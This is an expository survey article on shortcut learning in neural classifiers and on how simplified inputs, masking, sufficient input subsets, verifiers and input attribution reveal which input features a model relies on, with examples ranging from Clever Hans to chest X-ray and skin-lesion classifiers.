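# Simplified Inputs and Input Attribution as Tests for Shortcut Learning

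## Shortcuts, spurious features and what an input can show about them

Simplified inputs and input attribution are two kinds of methods for finding which parts of an input a machine-learning model relies on. Researchers use them, among other things, to look for shortcuts, which are rules that give a model a good test score but have little to do with the task. To make a simplified input, a researcher or an algorithm deletes, masks or smooths away content while preserving the model's prediction or its ability to learn the task. Input attribution leaves the input whole and gives each part a score intended to measure how much that part contributed to the model's output. Much of the work concerns classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, such as chest X-rays with and without pneumonia.

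A modern classifier learns its rule from examples that developers collect with the right answers, called labels, attached. The classifier is usually a neural network, in effect a large formula with many adjustable numbers, which outputs a confidence for every category. The training procedure, usually some version of stochastic gradient descent, compares these outputs with the labels for a small batch of examples, shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and moves on to the next batch. Nothing in this procedure is specific to lungs, so using any pattern in the pixels that correlates with the label will reduce the error, whether it is the cloudy patch a radiologist looks for or a tag that one hospital puts on its films.

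### Why an ordinary test set misses a shortcut

A network can memorise its training examples, so developers test it on examples they have held back. They normally split the data at random, which gives the training and test sets the same statistical make-up; the data are then called independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Such a test can reveal memorisation but not reliance on a misleading cue, because the random split puts the cue in both sets. If nine in ten pneumonia films in the collection bear the tag, about nine in ten of those in the test set do too, and a network that relies on the tag still scores well.

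Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave a toy example of shortcut learning. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their positions. At least three rules fitted the training pictures: shape, position and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. No i.i.d. test can tell these rules apart, however large it is. A test set that differs systematically from the training data (an out-of-distribution, or o.o.d., test) can, if it varies the relevant feature. Shuffling the sizes would have exposed a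 rule based on counting pixels, but not the position rule.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a real pneumonia classifier that performed well on X-rays from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital almost perfectly from signs such as a metal token in the image, which helped it predict pneumonia because hospitals differ in how many of their patients have the disease.

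They argued in 2020 that collecting more data of the same kind does not fix this, and later work suggests the same. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compare methods for repairing models that rely on shortcuts. They note that the validation split, which developers use to choose among candidate models, often contains the same cues as the training data, so a shortcut can survive both model selection and the final test. MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* describes research in which better performance on the data at hand did not remove the problem. The researchers studied chest X-rays, cancer histopathology images and hate speech, where such cues are much harder to spot than the background behind a cow.

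### A horse and a ruler

Research communities have different names for this problem. One is the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof for his owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what Hans could see and reported the results in *Clever Hans* (English edition 1911). When Hans wore large blinders but still saw the questioner, he answered correctly in 89 per cent of 56 trials. When he certainly did not see the questioner, he answered correctly in only two of 35 trials, or 6 per cent. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort does not explain the difference. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made unknowingly when the taps reached the right number. Hans would have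 passed an i.i.d. test, such as a thousand new sums asked in the usual way, because the questioners would still have given the cue.

In an earlier round, the blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had looked around them. Hans answered 72 per cent of those trials correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which put Hans's accuracy without sight at about half and made it seem that he did not need to see anybody. A test that removes a cue is informative only to the extent that the cue is actually removed.

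The evidence that a well-known skin-cancer classifier relied on rulers is weaker than the story's fame suggests. A Stanford team published the classifier in 2017, after training it on nearly 130,000 images and comparing it with 21 dermatologists. Roberto Novoa, a team member, said in Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor* that the algorithm was more likely to call a lesion cancer if the picture had a ruler in it, because pictures with rulers in the team's collection were more often malignant. According to The Daily Beast, this was because dermatologists tend to use a ruler only for lesions that worry them.

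Popular retellings go further and claim that an attribution method showed the ruler to be the most influential thing in the picture. *AI and the ruler*, a blog post (Alex, 2023), traced the story to *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018). The passage quoted in the post says only that the algorithm "appeared more likely" to read images with rulers as malignant, and it reports no test of this observation. Since the lesions next to rulers really were malignant more often, an accurate classifier that ignored rulers would also have called more of those pictures malignant. The team may well have been right about its own model, but the way to find out would have been to erase the rulers and run the model again. Rulers remain a concern. *DermArtifactDB*, a 2026 dataset that labels artifacts in public skin-image collections, has ruler markings as one of its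 seven categories, partly because of their documented effect on computer-aided diagnosis.

### What makes a feature spurious

A spurious feature predicts the label in a dataset but has no meaningful connection to the task. A shortcut is a decision rule based on spurious features that works on the usual test data but fails when those features no longer correlate with the label. Because a shortcut is a property of the model rather than the data, a dataset may contain many spurious features, such as rulers and tags, that a given model ignores.

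Identifying a feature as spurious requires knowledge of the task, not just the pixels. *More than skin deep* (University of Washington, 2024) describes an audit of several melanoma classifiers by researchers at that university and Stanford. Some false alarms came from the level of pigmentation in a benign lesion, and these seemed reasonable, since a dermatologist would most likely have ordered a biopsy too. Other errors came from the pinkness of the surrounding skin or the presence of hair, which dermatologists would not usually regard as medically relevant. Pigmentation and pinkness are both regularities of colour, and it takes knowledge of dermatology, which the training procedure lacks, to tell which one is relevant. Geirhos and colleagues concede more generally that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder".

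Formal definitions of spuriousness are meant to avoid relying on an observer's judgment by using a second set of data. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part adds information about the label beyond what the core part gives, but during deployment it adds none. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on where the model will be used. A ruler is spurious for a phone app that patients use at home, but perhaps not for a clinic whose doctors still measure only the lesions that worry them. The definition also misses some shortcuts. In the star-and-moon pictures, shape alone determines the label, so position adds no information and does not count as spurious, even though the network used it. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes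 that the field still lacks a unified formal definition and proposes one that considers both the data and the model's mistaken reliance on the feature.

Researchers who suspect a particular cue often don't need a general definition, because they can pair the cue with a different task and see which one the model follows. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) does this for vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and output a robot's movements. In training, each instruction appears with its own irrelevant visual cue. The test swaps the pairs. The shortcut rate is the share of swapped runs in which the robot attempts the cue's task instead of the instructed one. It is a better measure than the drop in success alone, because a robot that fumbles in unfamiliar conditions also succeeds less often, even if it isn't following the cue.

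A network may rely on the position of a star when its shape would do partly because of simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to learn the easiest feature that predicts the label. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures how simple a feature is by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes by that feature alone. A feature with a single cut-off needs one piece, while a feature along which the two classes alternate in seven bands needs six. Networks that had both kinds available used only the simple one, even in a variant where it could give 95 per cent accuracy and each banded feature could give 100. When the simple feature was removed from the data, the same kinds of network learned the banded ones perfectly. These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the pattern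 holds more widely. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related result for a setting in which the true label depends on whether two inputs agree. There, the spurious feature competes with the real signal during training and inevitably dominates when the spurious correlation is as strong as it can be.

### Three questions about an input

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcuts are spread across a network's layers. The shallow layers, nearest the input, contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and the deep layers mostly by losing the core feature. Masking and input attribution study shortcuts through the input rather than the layers.

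Masking replaces part of an input with a stand-in value, such as black pixels or a placeholder word, to imitate removing that part. The researcher then runs the model again and checks whether the prediction changes. The imitation is imperfect because the model still processes the stand-in, which can itself affect the prediction.

Input attribution usually produces a heatmap, an overlay that is brightest where the scores are high. In a textbook example, the heatmap highlights a copyright tag in the corner of a horse photograph but not the horse. The viewer can see which region mattered but has to work out what about it mattered. To check whether such scores can be trusted, researchers use planted shortcuts, which are spurious features they add to the training data so that they know what the model relies on.

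Results of either kind raise three questions that are easy to confuse: what the data allow a model to use, what this model can use, and what it uses on this particular input.

Training a model on only part of the input tests whether that part contains enough information to predict the label. Shah and colleagues used pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. A network trained on the photographs alone told cars from trucks 95.4 per cent of the time, but four types of network trained on the joined pictures did not use the photographs. Their predictions did not change when the researchers replaced the photograph with one from another picture drawn at random, but no longer tracked the label when they replaced the digit in the same way. The accuracy on photographs alone therefore did not show that the networks trained on the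 joined pictures had learned to tell cars from trucks.

A model may also be able to use a feature without relying on it for a given input. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that labelled a lush, hilly landscape with no animals in it as a herd of grazing sheep. The landscape alone is evidently enough for that network to produce the label "sheep". This doesn't show whether the landscape contributed to the label in a photograph with real sheep, since the sheep may have been enough there.

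### Sufficient and necessary parts

A subset of the input is sufficient if the model's confidence stays above a chosen threshold when the rest is masked. A feature is necessary if removing it changes the prediction while the rest of the input stays. For Hans, the sight of the questioner was both necessary and sufficient. He failed without it, and with it he answered just as well when Pfungst did not ask the question, even silently.

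A classifier can also use both the object and the background. Suppose a cow classifier takes only two inputs. The first, *o*, is 1 if the picture contains a cow-shaped object and 0 if not. The second, *b*, is 1 if the background is grass and 0 if not. The classifier's confidence in "cow" is the logistic function of (−4 + 6*o* + 6*b*). The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number x into a value between 0 and 1.

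| Object (*o*) | Background (*b*) | −4 + 6*o* + 6*b* | Confidence in "cow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.9997 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 0.02 |

With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the object alone is sufficient, and so is the background alone. Neither is necessary, because the model still answers "cow" with a confidence of 0.88 when either one is removed from the full picture. A method that looks for one sufficient subset might find the object and stop. Its user would then see a cow-shaped patch and conclude that the model recognises cows, without learning that the model would also call an empty meadow a cow with the same confidence.

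Another classifier gives no weight to grass, and its confidence is the logistic function of (−4 + 12*o*). If every cow in the collection stands on grass and every other picture has neither cow nor grass, the two classifiers label every training and test picture identically. At a threshold of 0.8, the object is a sufficient subset for both. Both also label photographs of cows on a beach correctly, so accuracy on those photographs would not distinguish them. Masking the object and keeping the grass does distinguish them, because the confidence is then 0.88 for the classifier that uses the background and 0.02 for the other.

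Scores can mislead on the same example. Removing either the object or the background from the full picture lowers the first classifier's confidence by 0.12, but removing both lowers it by 0.98. A score computed by removing one part at a time therefore makes each part look minor. The choice of threshold also matters, since at 0.9 only the whole picture is sufficient. The thorough approach is to test every combination of parts, which takes four runs of the model here but more than a million for an image cut into 20 patches.

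## Deleting words and pixels until only a sufficient part remains

Testing every combination of parts soon takes too many runs of the model, so practical methods repeatedly delete the part that seems to matter least and check the prediction after each deletion. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) did this with the words of a sentence in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* and called the procedure input reduction.

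### Input reduction, word by word

The procedure needs a measure of how much each word matters. Let *x* be a sentence, *y* the label that the model predicts for it, and *f*(*y* | *x*) the model's confidence in that label. The leave-one-out importance of the word *x*ᵢ is

*g*(*x*ᵢ | *x*) = *f*(*y* | *x*) − *f*(*y* | *x*₋ᵢ),

where *x*₋ᵢ is the sentence without that word. If deleting a word lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.6, the word scores 0.3. If deleting it makes the model more confident, the score is negative.

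For a sentence of *n* words, the exact calculation takes *n* extra runs of the model at every step, so Feng and colleagues used an approximation. A language network turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding. The gradient of the confidence with respect to the embedding gives the rate at which the confidence changes with each number. The dot product of the embedding and the gradient estimates how much confidence the model would lose if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming that the confidence changes linearly. One forward and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for every word. In their experiments, the approximation selected the same words for removal as the exact calculation.

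Input reduction deletes the least important word, recalculates the importance scores for the shorter sentence, and repeats until a deletion would change the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. To find the shortest possible remainder, Feng and colleagues added beam search, which follows several partly reduced versions in parallel. At each step it considers deleting any of the *k* least important words, where *k* is at most five and falls as the sentence gets shorter.

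Feng and colleagues tested networks from 2017 on three tasks. In SQuAD, the model reads a paragraph and marks the words that answer a question. In SNLI, it decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about an image. They shortened the question or hypothesis and left the paragraph, premise or image intact.

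One SQuAD paragraph reports where two American football teams stayed and trained before the Super Bowl. The Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University. The table shows the question about the Broncos as words are deleted from it. The model answered "Stanford University" at every step.

| Question at this step | Word deleted next | Confidence in the start and end of the answer |
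|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | Broncos | 0.90, 0.89 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | the | 0.92, 0.88 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | for | 0.91, 0.88 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | Bowl | 0.92, 0.89 |
| Where did practice the Super? | the | 0.94, 0.90 |
| Where did practice Super? | Where | 0.93, 0.90 |
| did practice Super? | | 0.40, 0.50 |

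The reduction first removed the only word that distinguishes the two teams, because the gradient ranked it as the least important. Without it, a reader can't tell which team the question is about, yet the model's confidence barely changed over the next five steps. Perhaps the network was matching "practice" in the question to "practiced at" in the paragraph, which would give the right answer here and the wrong one for the Panthers. The reduction alone doesn't show whether it was, but asking the same question about the Panthers would.

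### One or two words left

The reduced inputs averaged 2.27 words for SQuAD, 1.50 for SNLI and 2.30 for VQA. The models' confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. When a question about how Nikola Tesla had spent an investor's money was reduced to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Feng and colleagues tested whether people could also use these fragments by showing crowd workers either the original or the reduced version of 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. The workers' score on SQuAD, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 80.6 to 31.7. Their accuracy on VQA fell from 76.1 to 40.6 per cent. On SNLI, it fell from 76.4 to 27.7 per cent for entailment and from 76.2 to 60.6 per cent for contradiction, but only from 55.4 to 52.7 per cent for neutral pairs. The smaller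 drops for contradiction and neutral pairs don't necessarily mean that those fragments were informative, because someone who sees a premise followed by one stray word may simply avoid answering "entailment".

Other workers chose between the reduced input and a version of the same length with words deleted at random. They preferred the reduced input between 42 and 62 per cent of the time, so they found it not much better than the random version.

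Feng and colleagues also gave 50 reduced SNLI inputs from each of the three classes to a second model with a different architecture. It made the same prediction as the first for 81.3 per cent of them. One possible reason is that both models had learned the same cues from the same data, since SNLI hypotheses contain word patterns that let a model do well without the premise. Feng and colleagues knew of these patterns but attributed the models' behaviour on reduced inputs mainly to other causes.

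### Overconfidence and shifting importance

Feng and colleagues' main explanation is overconfidence. Training rewards a network for assigning high confidence to the correct label of a well-formed example, but it doesn't teach the network to assign low confidence to a fragment. They compare their reduced inputs to "rubbish examples", a term from image research for inputs, such as pure noise, that a network classifies with high confidence. To check whether training for too long was the cause, they ran input reduction on versions of the SQuAD model saved after every pass through the training data. The early versions gave similar results.

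A second part of the explanation is that importance scores shift as words are deleted. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third, after just one other word was deleted. Networks combine words in more complicated ways than the weighted sum a heatmap suggests, in which deleting one word would leave the other weights unchanged. Scores calculated on the full sentence may therefore be a poor guide to which words will matter after a few deletions.

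If overconfidence on fragments is the problem, training the model to doubt fragments should help. Feng and colleagues reduced every training example and then trained the existing models further to maximise

Σ log *f*(*y* | *x*) + λ Σ H(*f*(*y* | *x̃*)).

The first sum runs over the normal examples *x* and rewards confidence in the correct label. The second runs over the reduced examples *x̃*, and H is the entropy of the model's output, which is highest when the model spreads its confidence evenly over the labels. λ balances the two sums.

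| Task | Words left, before and after | Human score on originals | Human score on reduced inputs, before | Human score on reduced inputs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27, 4.97 | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI (all classes) | 1.50, 2.20 | | | |
| SNLI, entailment | | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neutral | | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradiction | | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| VQA | 2.30, 2.87 | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

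The models' accuracy on normal examples barely changed (77.4 to 78.0 on SQuAD, 61.6 to 61.5 on VQA, and unchanged at 85.7 on SNLI). The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on?" instead of "did". Training on randomly shortened inputs of the same lengths did not produce this improvement.

This makes a one-word remainder hard to interpret as evidence of a shortcut. The additional training more than doubled the length of the reduced SQuAD questions without lowering accuracy on full questions. The original two-word remainders therefore probably reflected, at least in part, how the model handled fragments it had never seen, and not only what it relied on in a normal question. The training helped less on SNLI, where hypotheses still shrank to about two words, and people still did much worse on the shortened versions than on the originals when the answer was "entailment".

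### Sufficient input subsets

Input reduction requires only that the predicted label stay the same, so a fragment can count as sufficient even if the model's confidence is much lower than on the full input. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) instead sets a confidence threshold τ and looks for all the separate parts of an input that reach it. It masks features rather than deleting them, so the method can be used on images and DNA sequences as well as text.

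A sufficient input subset *S* thus satisfies *f*(*x*_S) ≥ τ, where *x*_S keeps the features in *S* and masks the rest. Ideally, no smaller set inside *S* also reaches the threshold. Carter and colleagues look for a collection of such subsets that share no features and that together exhaust the evidence, so that the confidence falls below τ once all of them are masked. The algorithm has three stages:

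1. Starting from the full input, it tries masking each remaining feature in turn and permanently masks the one whose loss leaves the confidence highest. It repeats this until nothing is left, and records the order.
2. Starting from a fully masked input, it restores features in reverse order, beginning with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches τ. The restored features are the first subset.
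3. It masks that subset for good and repeats the first two stages on the remaining features, until these no longer reach τ together.

The first stage continues until every feature is masked, even after the confidence has dropped below the threshold τ, because the confidence sometimes recovers when more features are masked. Stopping at the first dip could miss a much smaller subset. The resulting subset is minimal only in the sense that masking any one of its features takes the confidence below τ. A smaller subset may exist that this order of masking didn't reach.

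The cow classifier from the previous section, with its score of −4 + 6*o* + 6*b* for object and grass, shows that the procedure's result can depend on the order in which the features are listed. Let the threshold be 0.8 and the mask value zero. Masking either feature of the full picture leaves a confidence of 0.88, so the two tie. If the program breaks ties by list order and the object is listed first, it masks the object first. The grass is then the last feature masked and the first restored. It reaches 0.88 by itself, so the algorithm reports the grass. If the grass is listed first, the algorithm reports the object for the same model.

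The third stage corrects this. After masking the grass, the algorithm finds that the object still gives 0.88 and reports it as a second subset. For the other classifier, which ignores the grass, it finds only one subset, the object, so the number of subsets distinguishes the two models.

The mask value can also change the outcome. Carter and colleagues replace a masked feature with its average over the data, because zeros affected predictions more in their tests. Suppose half the pictures show a cow on grass and half show neither. Both features then average 0.5, so the first classifier gives a fully masked picture a score of −4 + 3 + 3 = 2, or a confidence of 0.88. That exceeds the threshold before the algorithm has restored anything. In such cases the method reports no subset, because the model would reach the same decision for an average input.

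Ties also matter with real networks. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) mapped the pixels that survived backward selection in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. For one network, the pixels clustered along the bottom edge. They suspected that the order in which their program broke ties had caused this. When they added a tiny amount of random noise to the model's outputs, so that ties were broken at random, the cluster moved towards the centre of the images. Someone who saw only the first map might have concluded that the network relied on the ground beneath the objects.

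Even the full collection can leave out a cue, because its subsets share no features. Suppose an X-ray classifier is confident when an image contains a cloudy patch with either a hospital tag or a bed rail. If the algorithm finds the patch and the bed rail first, it masks both. The tag alone is not sufficient, so it never appears in the results. Carter and colleagues chose subsets without overlap to keep the search manageable and the output short.

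### Comparing models by their sufficient subsets

Carter and colleagues tried the method on networks that predict how highly a reviewer rated a beer's aroma. For comparison, they kept the same number of words but chose them by attribution scores, for instance from integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. These selections often fell well short of the threshold, so the highest-scoring words are not necessarily a sufficient subset. Keeping only the sentences that human annotators had marked as being about aroma also often lowered the network's confidence in its prediction, so the sentences a person would pick are not necessarily sufficient either.

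Grouping the subsets from many reviews showed that two networks with similar accuracy relied on different evidence. One processed each review word by word, and its subsets tended to combine several words, such as "complex" and "aroma". The other, a convolutional network, responded to short local patterns, and some of its subsets contained only "delicious" or "very nice". General praise predicts a high aroma score because people who like a beer tend to like everything about it. A network that relies on such praise will mispredict the aroma score when a review praises the taste but complains about the smell.

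In the tests on beer reviews and handwritten digits, a subset that was sufficient for one network was usually not sufficient for the other. By contrast, 81.3 per cent of reduced SNLI inputs carried over to a second model, but that test was less strict. The second model only had to give the same one of three labels, whereas in the beer and digit tests it also had to reach the confidence threshold.

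### Fewer runs for large images and program code

Backward selection is slow because every step tries removing each remaining feature. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so finding one subset takes about 525,000 runs of the model. An ImageNet image has 89,401 pixels at the network's input size and would take about four billion runs.

Carter and colleagues reduced this number with Batched Gradient SIS. The method calculates the gradient of the confidence with respect to the mask, which estimates for all pixels at once how much masking each one would lower the confidence. It then masks the 100 pixels with the smallest estimated effect, recalculates the gradient, and repeats. An ImageNet image needs about 900 steps, and a batch of 32 images took one or two minutes. The gradient determines only the order of the pixels. The algorithm still restores pixels until the actual model reaches the threshold,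 so the subset is sufficient, though it may be larger than one from the exhaustive search.

The two search methods can find different pixel subsets for the same model. On CIFAR-10, the gradient version found subsets concentrated near the edges of the image, even when it masked one pixel at a time. Both methods gave valid results because every subset met the threshold. The subsets show what the networks can use, but the pixels' locations partly depend on the search method. Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on the remaining pixels to test whether they carry real information about the label.

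Researchers also simplify program code in this way. *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) applies sufficient input subsets to language models that work with code. Programmers use an older software engineering technique, delta debugging, to shrink an input that makes a program crash. For a model that reads code, the shortened input must still produce the same prediction, rather than the same crash.

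Delta debugging cuts the input into chunks and checks whether any chunk alone preserves the prediction. If one does, the algorithm discards the rest and cuts that chunk further. If none does, it tries leaving out one chunk at a time, and if that fails too, it cuts more finely. It stops when removing any single remaining piece would change the prediction. Suppose a model flags an eight-line function as insecure. The algorithm tests lines 1 to 4, which the model does not flag, and then lines 5 to 8, which it does. It next tests lines 5 and 6 (not flagged), lines 7 and 8 (flagged), and line 7 alone (flagged). That takes five runs, compared with 36 for the exhaustive backward search. The advantage shrinks when the evidence is spread over the whole function, because the algorithm can discard few large chunks.

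A fragment of code may not be a valid program, and a model's response to broken code is open to the same doubt as its response to "did". Researchers can therefore require that every reduced version still parse, though this leaves a longer remainder. With code, unlike prose, a programmer can often check whether the property in question has survived, without having to judge whether the fragment looks meaningful. If the security flaw was on line 3 and the reduced version keeps only line 7, which writes to a log, the model has flagged harmless code.

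### What a verifier guarantees

All these methods test a subset with one replacement for the missing parts, and another replacement might change the prediction. A neural network verifier can rule this out within a region of inputs by proving that the prediction is the same for all of them. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of features *S* a sufficient explanation of an input *x* if the predicted label stays the same whenever the features in *S* keep their values and each of the others changes by at most ε.

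A toy example has three inputs with the values 0, 1 and 1. The network outputs 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2, so it predicts class 2. To check whether the second and third inputs are sufficient for this prediction, the verifier lets the first vary between 0 and 1 and carries the resulting range through the network. For example, a neuron with the weights 2, 2 and 1 receives between 3 and 5. The output for class 1 then lies between 15 and 22, and the output for class 2 between 46 and 55. These ranges do not overlap, so no value of the first input can change the prediction.

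The standard algorithm for finding a small explanation starts with all features fixed and lets them vary one by one, leaving a feature free whenever the verifier can prove that the label won't change. Bassan and colleagues made this faster by merging neurons that behave alike, which gives a smaller network with wider output ranges. A proof for the smaller network also holds for the original. When a proof fails, the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. This cut the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds on a network that classifies handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), and from about six and a half hours to just under three hours on one that classifies traffic signs.

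Such a proof covers only changes of at most ε to each pixel outside the explanation. Bassan and colleagues set ε to 0.01 for the digits and traffic signs and 0.001 for CIFAR-10. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, each pixel may change by at most one hundredth of the scale, which would leave a hospital tag visible. An explanation that omits the tag therefore doesn't show that the prediction would survive the tag's removal.

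Conversely, a subset can be sufficient when all the other pixels are masked and still fail the verifier's test. Bassan and colleagues calculated sufficient input subsets for 100 images per dataset, and only 22 per cent met their definition on MNIST, 6 per cent on the traffic signs and none on CIFAR-10. They present this as a weakness of unverified methods, which it is if the aim is a guarantee. But the original algorithm was not meant to guarantee that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the other pixels could not alter the label. It tested what happens when those pixels lose their content, which is closer to what is needed to find shortcuts.

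Letting the other features take any value would cover both tests. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) does this for traffic signs and speeds up the search by reusing facts the verifier proved in earlier steps. The explanations still contained 844 features on average, compared with 849 without the reuse. Some of those features may remain only because the algorithm keeps a feature fixed when the verifier runs out of time. Verifiers are also still too slow for the largest current models.

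### Why the smallest explanation is hard to find

Releasing features one by one gives an explanation from which no single feature can be removed, but not necessarily the smallest one. Suppose a tag is sufficient by itself, and two regions of the lung are sufficient together. If the algorithm releases the tag first, it ends with the two lung regions and can't release either. It therefore misses the smallest explanation, the tag, which is also the shortcut.

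The smallest explanation is the smallest set of features such that no allowed change to the other features changes the label. There are 2ⁿ possible sets for *n* features, and checking even one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. Finding the smallest set is among the hardest problems in a class called Σ₂ᵖ, whose problems have this "there is a set such that for every change" form. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve all cases with a number of calls to a verifier that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

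Some simpler networks avoid the difficulty. In a neural additive model, a small separate network processes each feature, and the model adds up their outputs. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the features cannot interact. A verifier bounds how far each feature's contribution can fall when that feature varies. The algorithm ranks the features by this worst-case fall, then uses a binary search to find how many of the top ones it must fix. On a breast cancer dataset, the smallest explanations had 4 features on average, compared with about 16 from the one-by-one method. Replacing the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced test values per check produced smaller explanations on two credit datasets, but only 31 and 25 per cent of them, respectively, were sufficient.

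This method applies to the cow classifier because the classifier is additive before the logistic function. The full picture scores 8, and the classifier answers "cow" as long as the score is at least 0. Letting either the object or the grass vary between 0 and 1 can lower the score by 6, and letting both vary can lower it by 12. Fixing either one is therefore enough to keep the answer "cow". The object and the grass are both smallest explanations, and proving that one of them is as small as possible does not show that the other exists.

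Additive models cannot represent a cue that matters only in combination with another. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) allows each small network to take several features and proves that finding the smallest explanation then becomes as hard as for general networks, even with a fixed limit on the number of features per small network. One of its two solutions applies when the interactions form small groups with no features in common. Each group can then be treated as a single feature, which makes finding the smallest explanation feasible again. On each of nine tabular datasets, with a distance of 0.1, this method gave smaller explanations on average than the one-by-one method. On HELOC, a dataset of credit applications, its explanations contained 21 per cent of the features, compared with 55 or 62 per cent for the one-by-one method, depending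 on the order in which features were released.

The other way is to define a sufficient explanation more strictly. Suppose two small networks share a feature that the explanation leaves free to be 0 or 1. Their outputs are −2 and 3 when the feature is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1. The sum is 1 either way, so the prediction stays the same. Under the stricter definition, each network can take its own worst value, so the sum can be −4 and the explanation fails. The algorithm can then treat each network separately, which makes the calculation manageable, but it may fix more features than necessary. Its explanations were the smallest on average for only four of the nine datasets.

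## How masking can itself change the prediction

When masking changes a prediction, the cause may be whatever replaced the masked content rather than the loss of that content. Missingness bias is a systematic shift in predictions caused by the masking itself.

### What a stand-in adds

Researchers often replace masked pixels with black because black usually has the value zero and so adds nothing to a weighted sum. But a deep network also adds constants at its layers, and its training images contained black areas that were informative about the label. A black square can therefore raise the network's confidence in some categories and lower it in others.

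Integrated gradients has a related problem because it multiplies each pixel's accumulated gradient by the difference between that pixel and the matching pixel of a blank image. If the blank image is black, every black pixel in the photograph scores zero, even if the network relies on a black hospital tag. The same pixels can score high when the blank image is white. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) discusses several choices of blank image and the assumptions behind each.

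Filling the masked area with the dataset's average colour avoids extreme values but leaves a flat patch with sharp edges. Blurring avoids the edges by keeping some of the content. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) could still roughly tell what was in entirely blurred pictures. Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the gap with realistic content, based on the surroundings and the model's training pictures. If most cows in those pictures stood on grass, the model may put grass back behind a cow whose background a researcher has erased. The classifier would then make the same prediction, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that it didn't need the grass.

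*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) notes that evaluations on text usually delete words or replace them with fixed values. Deleting "not" from "the film was not good" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. A placeholder word marks the gap, but a model trained without the placeholder has not learned to treat it as a blank.

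### Flatworms, crosswords and mazes

Jain and colleagues compared two image classifiers of similar size, ResNet-50 and ViT-S. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. It needs a complete picture, so researchers have to paint over whatever they want to remove. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a token that includes its position. Because it processes the tokens as a set, researchers can leave some out and run the model on the rest.

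When Jain and colleagues blacked out parts of a flatworm photograph, ResNet-50 classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. ViT-S, with the same patches dropped from its input, classified it as a flatworm or a sea slug. Across 10,000 photographs with a random half of each blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few categories such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. "Crossword puzzle" is an understandable label for a picture covered in black squares, so we learn little from it about what the network relied on in the original photograph.

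ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the new predictions were largely unrelated to the original category. Using the average colour or random colours instead of black gave similar results. Blurring reduced the bias but left some of the content in the picture.

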